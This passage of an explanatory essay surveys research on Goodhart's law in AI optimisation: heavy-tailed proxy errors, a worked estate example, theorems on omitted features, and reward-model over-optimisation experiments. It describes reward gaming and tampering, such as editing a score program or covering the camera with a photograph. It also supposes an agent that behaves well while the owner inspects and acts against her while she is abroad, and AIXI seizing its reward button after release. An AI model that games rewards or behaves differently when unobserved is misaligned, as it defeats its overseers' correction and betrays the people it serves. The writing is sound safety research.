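| Falls to its minimum | Strong | Strong |

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies these results to general-purpose AI. It keeps the 2024 meaning of "strong" and adds the term "benign" for the case where optimisation stays useful.

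Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence between V and the error does little harm when the two jointly follow bell curves and V varies more than the error. V then rises in proportion to U, at a rate that depends on how V and the error are correlated. If the error varies more than V and is negatively correlated with it strongly enough, V can fall as U rises. But on joint bell curves the slope is the same for ordinary plans as for extreme ones, so an engineer could discover the problem from a modest sample, which is no longer assured when the tails are heavy.

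Their second result, which is odder, assumes that the errors are heavy-tailed and that large ones occur mostly on plans with V near zero, its minimum. V then falls to zero as the search gets stronger, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. With a lighter tail, huge errors are rare except where V is extremely low, so a plan with a huge error is almost certainly a terrible one. A designer who made the errors less extreme, without changing which plans they fall on, could in principle make the outcome worse.

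*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies picking the best of a limited number of samples. It finds no "severe catastrophic Goodhart behavior" for a class of scores whose tails can be heavier than exponential but not as heavy as a power law. For these scores, the highest of N samples grows only slowly with N, so a moderate N can't push the score very far. This limit is useful, but even a modest rise in the proxy can do damage if the errors reduce V.

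### Which errors real objectives have

Very little is known about how the error is distributed, because measuring it requires knowing V. Kwa and colleagues instead measured the distribution of U in two open reward models, which are networks trained on human judgements to score a language model's outputs. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The distributions looked roughly bell-shaped, except that the shape was ambiguous for Starling's scores on random strings. The researchers also ran an algorithm that edits a text token by token to raise its score. It found no text with an enormous reward. The best scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary outputs.

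This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, since U would rarely be light-tailed if its error weren't. But random samples are weak evidence about extremes, and the editing algorithm could try only a tiny fraction of the possible token sequences, of which Kwa and colleagues estimate there are more than 10^2000. The two models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

If the errors were light-tailed and independent of V, a stronger search should never make things worse, yet experiments on reward models do find over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on V, so that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the text worse. They allow that a better search for heavy tails might still find them, or that the reward models in those experiments had heavier-tailed errors than the models they measured.

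Independence is the least plausible assumption. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers a person rating plans for AI safety research, and points out that more complicated plans probably vary more in quality and are also harder to rate. A commenter on the essay adds that if a plan manipulates its rater with superhuman skill, the rating no longer tracks quality at all, and the error is nothing like random noise. Dependence can also help, since some excellent plans, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. So the theorems are most useful for showing what would have to be true of the errors, and someone still has to find out whether it is true for real objectives.

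### Whether gradient descent behaves like random search

Engineers train large neural networks by gradient descent, not by drawing random networks and keeping the best. Gradient descent makes many small adjustments, each in the direction that most improves the score. Arbital treats this as selection over a very large implicit set of options. Garrabrant was less sure, and asked whether this kind of local search spoils a proxy in the same way as sampling does.

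An AI system could help design a rocket in two ways. It could produce designs that meet a written specification, which a person looks through until she approves of one, or it could also optimise each design against an accurate model of her approval. Garrabrant suspected that approval is a good guide among designs that haven't been tailored to win it, but a bad one among designs that local search has tailored to win it. To test this, he proposed comparing plans with the *same* U, some found by sampling and some by local search, to see which had the higher V.

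Two participants in the discussion tried this with small neural networks. They trained one network to serve as V and a second, U, to imitate it from 50 sample points. They then drew a million random points and improved each with 50 steps of gradient descent on U. At equal U, the improved points had lower V than the random ones, as Garrabrant had feared. But the result reversed when they trained U to match the slopes of V at the sample points instead of its values.

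John Maxwell's answer in the same discussion helps to explain why slopes matter. The slope of U is the slope of V plus the slope of the error, so local search mostly follows whichever is steeper, and even a tiny error can be steep. Let V = x for x between 0 and 10, and let the error be 0.01 × sin(1000x). By the 2e bound, a planner that finds the highest U loses at most 0.02. Gradient descent in very small steps would climb the nearest ripple and stop there, exploiting the error but barely optimising V, which would average about 5. The best of 100 random draws would reach about 9.9. Maxwell describes a more harmful arrangement, in which the error has tall, narrow peaks with broad bases. Random draws would seldom hit the peaks, but gradient descent would climb them from a long way off.

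Another contributor expected local search to be *safer* in the rocket case. Working rockets are probably surrounded by many almost-working ones, so small improvements lead towards them from many starting points. A design that happens to spell out a persuasive message to the experimenter is fragile, and few nearby designs lead to it. This argument and Garrabrant's worry rely on opposite guesses about the space of rocket designs.

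Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, expects gradient descent and random search to be about equally prone to Goodhart's law when they apply equal optimisation pressure, with the better method varying between experiments. He reads the reversal in the neural-network experiment as weak evidence for this. In practice, he expects gradient descent to both over-optimise more and perform better, because it is a far more powerful optimiser than any feasible random search. A common way to compare them is to count a search through 2^n random plans as n bits of optimisation, so searching a million plans is about 20 bits. One participant in the discussion guessed that training an image classifier by gradient descent applies between thousands and trillions of bits. In the heavy-tailed example, V peaked at a little over four bits.

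## What better beliefs add

A planner ranks plans by what the belief module predicts, no matter how many plans it compares. If the belief module wrongly predicts that a plan will fail, the planner passes over it, even if the plan would raise U a great deal. More accurate beliefs correct such mistakes, so the agent learns new ways to raise the same U. Some of these ways convert resources that don't affect U into things that raise it. Others change the measurement instead of the thing measured.

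### An estate with two goods

Suppose an agent divides 50 units of land between two goods, wheat and woodland. At the start there are 10 units of wheat and 40 of woodland. The owner values both, and an extra unit of either is worth less to her the more of it she already has:

V = √wheat + √woodland

V therefore starts at √10 + √40, or about 9.49. The engineers left woodland out of the proxy, so U is the number of units of wheat.

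Each step of a plan turns 5 units of woodland into wheat. At first the agent believes that wheat would grow on only 15 of the 40 units. It makes one plan, carries it out and stops. The engineers can extend the planner from 3 steps to 8, and they can correct the agent's beliefs with a soil survey, which shows that wheat would grow anywhere on the estate.

| Beliefs | Planner | Units converted | U | V |
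|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 steps | 15 | 25 | 10.00 |
| Old | 8 steps | 15 | 25 | 10.00 |
| New | 3 steps | 15 | 25 | 10.00 |
| New | 8 steps | 40 | 50 | 7.07 |

Neither upgrade causes the harm alone. An agent with the longer planner but the old beliefs expects a fourth step to gain no wheat, and one with the survey but the old planner can't convert more than 15 units in 3 steps. An engineer who tested the upgrades one at a time might reasonably conclude that both were safe. But if the agent made a new 3-step plan every season instead of planning only once, the survey alone would cause the harm, and the woodland would be gone in three seasons.

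Testing U wouldn't have helped either, because U correctly ranks all four plans the old agent knew. Those plans were to convert 0, 5, 10 or 15 units, and their V is 9.49, 9.79, 9.95 and 10.00. Past 15 units, V declines slowly at first, returning to 9.49 at 30 units. The last two 5-unit steps then lower it by 0.54 and 1.87.

### When better beliefs raise true utility

Better beliefs can also prevent harm. Suppose the agent with the 8-step planner makes the opposite mistake and believes that wheat will grow everywhere, when it will grow on only 15 of the 40 wooded units. The agent clears all 40 and ends up with 25 units of wheat, 25 of bare ground and no woodland, for a V of 5. With an accurate survey, it would have cleared only those 15 units, for a V of 10.

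Or suppose the agent discovers a seed that doubles the crop from each unit of land. If it plants the whole estate with it, the crop is worth 100 of the old units of wheat and V is 10.00. This is slightly more than at the start, so the owner is better off even though U omits half of what she wants. The best use of the new seed would leave a third of the land as woodland and give a V of 12.25.

So the effect of knowledge on V depends on which facts the agent learns. Gaining information never lowers a perfect planner's U on average, though, because the planner could always ignore it.

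Marklund and colleagues treat an agent's ignorance as protection, although their model gives the agent complete knowledge of its environment. Their coding agent for an electricity grid could act at random without much danger, since it would need considerable competence even to get a code change accepted. It can loosen the safety limits and alter the simulator only once it has learned how both work. They also suggest that two common restraints in training, stopping early and keeping a system close to its original behaviour, work by limiting what the agent learns about its environment.

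This protection has a serious drawback, because people often want an agent for what it might discover. Marklund and colleagues give the example of rewarding an agent for curing cancer, which a designer can do without knowing how to cure it. The ignorance that keeps an agent from finding a harmful shortcut may also keep it from finding the cure.

### What happens to the features U leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the estate example. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, all of which people value, so V rises with each one. The proxy U counts only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each one it counts. Each attribute has a minimum value. Raising any attribute uses more of a shared budget, and the agent can reach only states within that budget. It moves the world gradually through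 these states until U is as high as the budget allows.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute that U leaves out is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above that value, the agent could lower it a little, which would free part of the budget without changing U, and use that part to raise an attribute that U counts. This would increase U, so the state wouldn't be final. On the estate, this means that no trees are left.

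The proof depends on the shared budget. If the woodland stood on bare rock and used no water or labour that wheat could use, an agent that counted only wheat would gain nothing by clearing it. Better beliefs can change this, because the agent may find a use for something that was useless to it before. If it learned how to turn rock into soil, for example, it would have a reason to clear the woodland.

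The model also assumes that an omitted attribute always competes with the ones that U includes, but real attributes sometimes support each other. The owner of the estate may care about healthy soil, which U omits, but an agent that wants to produce wheat for many years has its own reason to look after the soil. The theorem doesn't cover such attributes, because it assumes that making the soil worse would allow more wheat to be grown. We would need evidence from outside the model to know how many of the things people value are useful to an agent in this way, and for how long.

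An omitted attribute at its floor is not always a disaster, as the doubled crop showed. The second theorem gives a condition under which it is. For every level of V, the set of states that stay within the budget and reach at least that level, ignoring the floors, must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must either break the budget or push V below that level. If the condition holds, then for any fixed incomplete proxy and any level of V, optimisation eventually takes V below that level, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, the agent can raise some incomplete proxy as far as possible while V keeps returning to a tolerable level.

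Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition if V and the cost are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, and if the cost of one more unit never shrinks towards zero. Diminishing returns here means that the amount of V an attribute yields per unit of budget falls towards zero as the attribute grows. On the estate, one more unit of wheat is at first worth twice as much as a unit of woodland. The two are worth the same at 25 units each, and when only 5 units of woodland remain, a unit of woodland is worth three times as much as a unit of wheat. The agent keeps exchanging woodland for wheat because U doesn't reflect the change.

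Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content. V is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four must add up to no more than 100. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, V rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find an eventual loss whichever two attributes the designers choose. If the proxy is the sum of its two attributes and no attribute can fall below zero, those two end at about 7.1 each and the others at 0, for a V of about 14.1. An even split among all four would give 20. They say that this example meets the second theorem's condition, but it can't show unlimited loss because the limit on the squares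 keeps V from falling below −20.

This model has no belief module. It assumes that the agent gets U as high as the budget allows, which requires finding every useful exchange. The agent with the old beliefs stops at 25 units of wheat when 50 are possible, so neither theorem applies to it. The soil survey and the longer planner together make the assumption true. The theorems therefore describe where an agent ends up once its beliefs and planner are good enough, but don't specify how good those must be.

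### Neth's conditions

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but thinks that compactness is the wrong condition for the second. It is too weak in one way, because it shows only that V would collapse if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. In his example, V is the sum of two features, x and y, the proxy is x, both floors are 0, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. Optimising the proxy brings x to about 4.25 and y to 0, so V ends at about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where V is 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), where V is 4, even though compactness holds in both cases.

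In another respect, the condition is too strong, because it rules out any V that has a worst possible value. If V can never fall below some level, then every state within the budget has a V at or above that level, and the set of those states is unbounded when the floors are ignored. In the estate example, V can't go below 0, so the second theorem doesn't apply, even though V clearly falls.

Neth proposes two replacements:

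- **Minimal Balance:** in every attainable state where V is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every attainable state that has it at its floor is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, the first theorem implies that optimising the proxy misses the best outcome. If Actual Balance holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing. The estate satisfies both conditions because V is highest at 25 units of each good, and no division without woodland does better than 7.07, compared with 9.49 at the start. On Neth's two measures of the loss, the agent ends 2.93 below the best attainable V and 2.42 below the starting point. Finding out what the owner really wants and maximising that instead would therefore be worth up to 2.93 in this example.

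These conditions require less of V than compactness does. Minimal Balance needs only a fact about which states are best, and Actual Balance needs only a ranking, which may be incomplete. That makes the argument easier to accept for someone who doubts that people have a precise utility function.

However, Actual Balance is a large part of the conclusion. Given the first theorem, only one more step is needed to get from Actual Balance to the claim that the proxy eventually does harm, so the argument is about as strong as the case for Actual Balance. Neth argues that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. A university department that maximises its number of publications may be better off even if its papers become slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all. This seems right for many things that people care about, and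 it is hard to doubt for something like breathable air. Actual Balance is less secure when the agent's discoveries enlarge the budget. With the doubled crop, the estate without woodland has a V of 10.00, which is higher than at the start, so Actual Balance fails while Minimal Balance still holds.

Neth also stresses that the results concern the long run and don't predict how soon V will fall. On the estate, V stays above its starting level until the agent has converted 30 units, three quarters of the woodland. A department, a firm or an AI system might likewise keep V above its starting level for a long time.

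### Leaving a feature out and getting its weight wrong

The proxies in these theorems ignore at least one feature entirely. As Neth points out, a proxy can also count every feature but combine them wrongly, and his model doesn't directly cover this case. The estate example suggests that the difference matters. The table shows where an agent ends up if it knows the soil fully, plans perfectly and can divide the land as finely as it likes.

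| U | Wheat | Woodland | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| √wheat + 0.9 × √woodland | 27.6 | 22.4 | 9.99 |
| √wheat + 0.5 × √woodland | 40 | 10 | 9.49 |
| wheat only | 50 | 0 | 7.07 |
| wheat + 0.9 × woodland | 50 | 0 | 7.07 |

The owner loses almost nothing if U under-rates woodland by a tenth, and if U under-rates it by half, she ends up as well off as she was at the start. The U in the last row counts woodland at nine tenths of the value of wheat, yet the agent clears all of it, because a unit of wheat always adds 1 to the score and a unit of woodland always adds 0.9, however scarce woodland becomes. Including a feature in U therefore protects it only if U also reflects how much more the feature matters as it runs out. An engineer who found that U omitted woodland and just added a term for it might not fix the problem.

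### Changing the measurement

So far, U has depended on the wheat itself. In practice, the agent would need some way to measure the wheat, such as a camera above the fields and a program that counts the wheat in its pictures. Both are physical things on or near the estate, so a sufficiently accurate world model would include them.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways for an agent to interfere with such a system. It can tamper with the reward function, here by editing the counting program to always report a million units, or with the reward function's input, here by hanging a photograph of a wheat field in front of the camera. Both differ from gaming a reward function, where the measurement works as designed but rewards the wrong thing. The agent that clears the woodland is gaming U, since the wheat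 it reports is real.

In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can, and if doing so would increase the reward it observes. Using the photograph met both conditions from the first day, but the old agent didn't use it because it didn't know what a photograph would do to the count. Everitt and colleagues expect tampering to become more common as agents become more capable, including at making predictions in unfamiliar environments.

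An agent may not need to understand an exploit to use it, though. In a 1950s experiment, rats that could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains did so until they forgot to eat and sleep. They didn't understand how the electrode worked. Trial and error can find the same exploit as a good world model if the agent happens to try it and the reward follows quickly. A world model matters more for exploits that need several steps in the right order, none of which is rewarded by itself. Everitt and colleagues give the possible example of a Super Mario game, some versions of which have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set the score directly.

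Tampering isn't always worse than gaming. If the agent hangs up its photograph and then leaves the land alone, V stays at 9.49 and the agent is useless but harmless. If it fells the woodland and dyes the ground the colour of wheat, the owner has only 10 units of wheat, and V falls to 3.16. As with omitted features, the harm depends on whether raising the score uses up something people need.

Whether better beliefs lead to tampering depends on what U scores. If U scores the camera's count, the plan with the photograph scores very well. But the agent could instead apply its present U to the land it predicts each plan would produce. It would then predict 10 units of wheat behind the photograph and score the plan at 10. Demski and Garrabrant credit this design to Daniel Dewey. They remark that reward-seeking agents work against one safeguard after another, and that this design makes the problem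 vanish. Everitt and colleagues discuss a design based on the same principle, and argue that the right combination of designs removes the incentive for both kinds of tampering, however capable the agent becomes.

That result is strong, but it covers only tampering. An agent that scores the predicted land still clears all the woodland, because the predicted land has 50 units of wheat. The design also requires the engineers to define wheat in terms of the agent's world model, which is likely harder than installing a camera.

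The source of the feedback also matters. Demski and Garrabrant describe earlier work by Everitt and others on the usual arrangement, in which feedback about a state comes from that same state. A state in which a photograph covers the camera then gets an excellent report. If reports on each state can come from elsewhere, such as a neighbour who can see over the fence, the agent can learn the correct values even when some of the reports are false.

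### Would a better-informed agent know what people meant?

An agent clever enough to find all these plans would surely also see that the owner wants her woodland. It can seem absurd that a machine that understands soil, cameras and computer code would take "more wheat" so literally.

The agent in the classic argument understands what its owner wants. In the formula for choosing an action, everything the agent knows is in P(o | a), its predictions about what each action would lead to. That includes the owner's wishes as well as facts like how the fields drain. U(o) is a separate function, and learning about the owner doesn't change it. Suppose the agent knows V exactly. It then predicts that converting 15 units gives a V of 10.00 and a U of 25, and that converting 40 gives a V of 7.07 and a U of 50. It converts 40 because that gives the higher U, even though it knows the owner would prefer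 15.

Knowledge of V can still affect what the agent does if V affects U. Suppose the owner inspects the estate after every step, and would dismiss the agent and replant her trees if it converted more than 15 units. An agent that foresees this will stop at 15 and look as if it shares her values. If it also foresees a month when she will be abroad, it may wait and clear the rest then. So a better understanding of people can improve an agent's behaviour while they can enforce their wishes, but it can also help the agent tell when they cannot.

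Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns from rewards. Its programmers might press a reward button whenever it does something they like, hoping it will use its intelligence to work out what they want. AIXI would earn some rewards by doing so, but it would earn more by taking control of the button. Demski and Garrabrant add that such a system might behave as intended during training and take control only after its release.

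The objection is much stronger against an agent whose goal refers to people's wishes, such as "do whatever the owner wants". Learning more about V does change what that agent pursues, and designs in which an agent is uncertain about its own utility function build on this idea. But then U has to refer to the owner's wishes in a way the agent can't exploit. Demski and Garrabrant call this the problem of finding "stable pointers to what we value". The agent must pick out the right person in its world model, and changing her wishes must not be easier than satisfying them. They imagine a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. An agent whose goal was to satisfy people's preferences, whatever they were, could do very well by handing it out.

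The reply to the objection also relies on premise 1, because it treats what the agent knows about V as separate from what the agent pursues. If one training process produces both the knowledge and the goals, an agent's understanding of what people want might shape its goals, which the modular agent's design rules out.

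## Experiments that hold the proxy fixed and strengthen the system

Premises 4 and 5 predict what happens to V when a system gets stronger and its proxy stays the same. Researchers can test this directly by choosing V themselves, giving the system only U to pursue, and using V only to measure the results. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries out actions and a training algorithm makes the ones that earned a high reward more likely. The network, called a policy, maps observations directly to actions. It has no separate world model or planner to upgrade, so researchers have had to strengthen it in other ways.

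### Nine proxies in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic attempt at this kind of experiment. Their four simulated tasks were driving some of the cars on a highway, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, playing the Atari game Riverraid, and setting social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies for these tasks and trained networks of different sizes on each, with the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

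| Simulation | What is wrong with U | Did V fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
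| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of the patient's costs | Yes, gradually |

V fell under five of the nine proxies. The clearest case is the proxy that rewards average speed. Smaller networks let a car from the on-ramp merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because most of the cars were already on the highway and no longer had to brake, but the average commute got much longer because the people on the ramp never got anywhere.

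Four of the five falls came suddenly at some network size, so an engineer extending the trend from smaller networks would not have expected them. Pan and colleagues tried to catch the bad policies with three automatic detectors, which compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

Some of the falls depend heavily on the researchers' choice of V. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse only on political cost, since people might resent restrictions that arrive before any visible illness. In the insulin simulation, the larger network's treatment reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but V was the patient's expected bill, which rose because the extra insulin cost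 more than the emergency visits it prevented. A patient who got insulin free might consider the same treatment an improvement.

The kind of mistake in U seems to matter too. V fell with only one of the four proxies that count the right things with the wrong weights, but with four of the five that measure the wrong thing or measure it in the wrong place. This fits the estate example, in which a slightly wrong weight could be almost harmless but leaving woodland out was not. But nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and one of the apparently harmless weightings proved harmful when the researchers trained the agent for longer.

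Pan and colleagues also found that U and V were positively correlated in most of the cases they checked, including some in which the network exploited U. The correlation was weaker after training than before, but still high. So an engineer could not have inferred from a high correlation that U was safe to optimise.

### Which upgrades improved beliefs

Network size was the main test. Pan and colleagues also strengthened agents in three other ways, each in a single simulation:

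- **Longer training**, in Riverraid. U and V rose together at first, and then V fell while U kept rising.
- **Finer control**, in traffic. When the policy could set a car's acceleration more precisely, V fell and U stayed about the same.
- **Better observations**, in the epidemic. More random testing for the virus led to a slightly lower V, with no clear effect on U.

Pan and colleagues treat all four as ways of enlarging the set of policies an agent can find. In terms of the modular agent, better observations count as better beliefs, because more testing gives the agent more accurate information about who is infected. Finer control is closer to better planning, since it adds options, although it doesn't change how the agent searches them. Longer training and larger networks probably improve both beliefs and planning. A trained network may get better at predicting consequences and at choosing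 between them, and these experiments can't separate the two effects.

This leaves very little evidence about the effect of better beliefs alone. The one test that isolated beliefs found a small fall in V in one simulation, without the rise in U that the classic argument predicts. Perhaps several policies scored about equally well on U, and the better-informed agent happened to choose one with a lower V. The finer-control test has the same problem. The support for premises 4 and 5 therefore comes mainly from experiments with larger networks and longer training.

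### A reward model in place of people

The simulations used hand-written proxies, but chatbot developers more often optimise against a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Checking whether people prefer the results would require a huge number of new human judgements. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. A small model's score is U and the gold model's score is V.

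The researchers raised U in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest U, as the planner does with N plans drawn at random. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model to write answers with a high U.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, one small reward model picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, and V dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, and the experiment counts them as correct. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation, because the experiment measures how far U departs from the gold model but not how far the gold model departs from what people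 want.

To measure how far optimisation has changed the language model, they use KL divergence. The calculation takes each possible answer y, divides its probability after optimisation, π(y), by its probability before, π₀(y), takes the logarithm, and averages over the answers that the optimised system gives:

KL = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

If optimisation changes nothing, KL is 0. If a system used to answer "yes" half the time and now does so 90% of the time, KL is 0.37. If it now always gives an answer it used to give once in a thousand tries, KL is ln 1000, or 6.9. For best-of-n, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

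### Where V peaks

V rose and then fell as optimisation went on. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each method, using the square root of KL as the distance d from the starting model. V is measured from the starting model's average, so it is 0 at d = 0. The constant α reflects how well optimisation works early on, and β reflects how strongly the errors in U reduce V. Both constants differ between the two methods.

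To find the peak, set the slope of the curve to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β ln d − β. This gives:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted formula for V | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| V at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

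(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the height of the best-of-n peak, but that is its distance.)

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. V peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and returns to 0 when d is 5, which would take about 200 billion. If α is 1 and β is 0.4 for reinforcement learning, again made-up values, V peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5 and returns to 0 when d is 12.2. Whatever the constants, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance where V peaks, and reinforcement learning loses it at about 2.7 times that distance.

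Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training. Both formulas also imply that V falls without limit as d grows. That goes far beyond the data, and it can't be true for best-of-n, which can never do worse than the worst answer the model can write.

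This is good evidence that premise 5 can hold for a learned proxy. With independent bell-curve errors, V could have kept rising, and Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect. For instance, if longer answers are always better in a reward model's training examples, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

The two methods also bear on Garrabrant's question of whether local search spoils a proxy in the same way as sampling. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare them. At equal U they looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had lower V at first but reached a higher peak, which is roughly what Shah expected of the more powerful optimiser.

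Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to where it started. In this experiment the penalty improved V no more than stopping earlier would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings. They also worked out what should happen if developers train a new reward model at regular intervals instead of holding the proxy fixed. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, k rounds covering a total distance d give a final V that is βd × ln k higher than a single run of the same distance. With the made-up numbers above, a single run to d = 12.2 gains nothing, and four rounds of about 3 each gain 6.8. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from the fitted curve and didn't test it.

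### Larger reward models and larger policies

Larger reward models produced higher peaks in V and a smaller β. More training data also helped, except that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. So the damage depends a lot on how good U is.

The size of the policy matters more for the classic argument, according to which a more capable system exploits the errors in a given U more. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimised against the same reward model. The larger one wrote better answers before optimisation and gained less from it, but it didn't over-optimise more. V peaked at almost the same KL for both models, and the gap between U and V was almost the same too. A second comparison, with a much larger reward model, gave similar results.

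This is a problem for the view that greater capability of any kind makes a flawed objective more dangerous. It is less of a problem for premise 4, which is about stronger optimisation. In these experiments, the optimisation pressure comes from the number of answers or the amount of training, and the language model only supplies the candidates. A larger model supplies better candidates without searching any harder for a high U. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that a larger policy may simply be a more accurate model of the human-written answers it first learned from.

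Pan and colleagues did find that network size mattered. The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. Their networks learned each task from scratch, so a small network may have been unable to learn the harmful behaviour. Gao and colleagues started with language models that could already write, and compared them at equal KL divergence.

Two model sizes, only a factor of five apart, are also weak evidence for a general rule. Both models belonged to the GPT-3 family and were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold for models that can. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter, partly because recent models can reason about how they are being evaluated. They also argue that a model and its evaluator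 can adapt to each other during training and settle on shared blind spots. An experiment with a fixed proxy excludes this mutual adaptation, so it could understate reward hacking in systems whose evaluators change.

### Exact planning in small worlds

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses grids, trees and random networks of states small enough to solve exactly. Its planning algorithm is given the effects of every action. One setting controls how strongly the agent favours actions with a high U, from choosing at random to always choosing the action with the highest U. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the modular agent of the classic argument, because the agent's beliefs are perfect and the researchers can strengthen its planner separately.

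Karwowski and colleagues made each set of proxies by blending the true reward with an unrelated random one in different proportions. V rose and later fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and they call the effect common but not universal. The percentage isn't an estimate for real systems, because it depends on how many of the proxies were close to the true reward, and because nobody designed these rewards to achieve anything. A case also counts as having no decline if V levels off far below its best possible value, so the absence of a decline doesn't mean the outcome was good.

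Their explanation of the declines is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. The total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for taking that action in that state. Raising U therefore means moving through the solid in a fixed direction until reaching a face, then sliding along the face in whichever direction still raises U.

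A fenced field is a two-dimensional version. U rewards a walker for every metre she goes north, but her employer wants progress in a direction 40° west of north. While she walks due north, each metre brings 0.77 metres of true progress. Then she reaches a fence that runs 20° north of east, and she can only get further north by following it east. Each metre along the fence takes her 0.34 metres further north but 0.34 metres backwards by her employer's measure. If her employer had wanted her to go only 10° west of north, each metre along the fence would still have brought 0.17 metres of true progress.

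The walker moves in the direction of U until it meets the fence, then slides along it. Sliding lowers V if V points to the opposite side of U from the slide and the angle between U and V is larger than the angle between U and the perpendicular to the fence. This is less likely when the angle between U and V is small. More optimisation makes it more likely, because each successive face of the fence meets the direction of U more squarely, so sliding along it gains less U. Before the walker reaches the fence, V always improves as long as the angle between U and V is below 90°.

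The same geometry gives a stopping rule for engineers who know that the angle between U and V is at most θ. They should stop when the gain in U per unit of distance drops below sin θ times what it would be moving straight in the direction of U. For the walker, that straight-line gain is 1, so the threshold is sin θ. If θ is 40°, the threshold is 0.64, and she correctly stops at the fence, where the gain would be only 0.34. If θ is 10°, the threshold is 0.17, and she correctly carries on.

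In the experiments this rule prevented every decline, but it also gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward, depending on the environment. It gave up this reward because it guards against the worst V within the angle θ. An employer who wanted the walker to go 40° *east* of north would have gained 0.87 metres for every metre she followed the fence, and the rule would have stopped her anyway. The guarantee also disappears if the true angle is larger than θ, which is a serious weakness because an engineer who could measure the angle reliably would already know a good deal about V.

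### More data for the reward model

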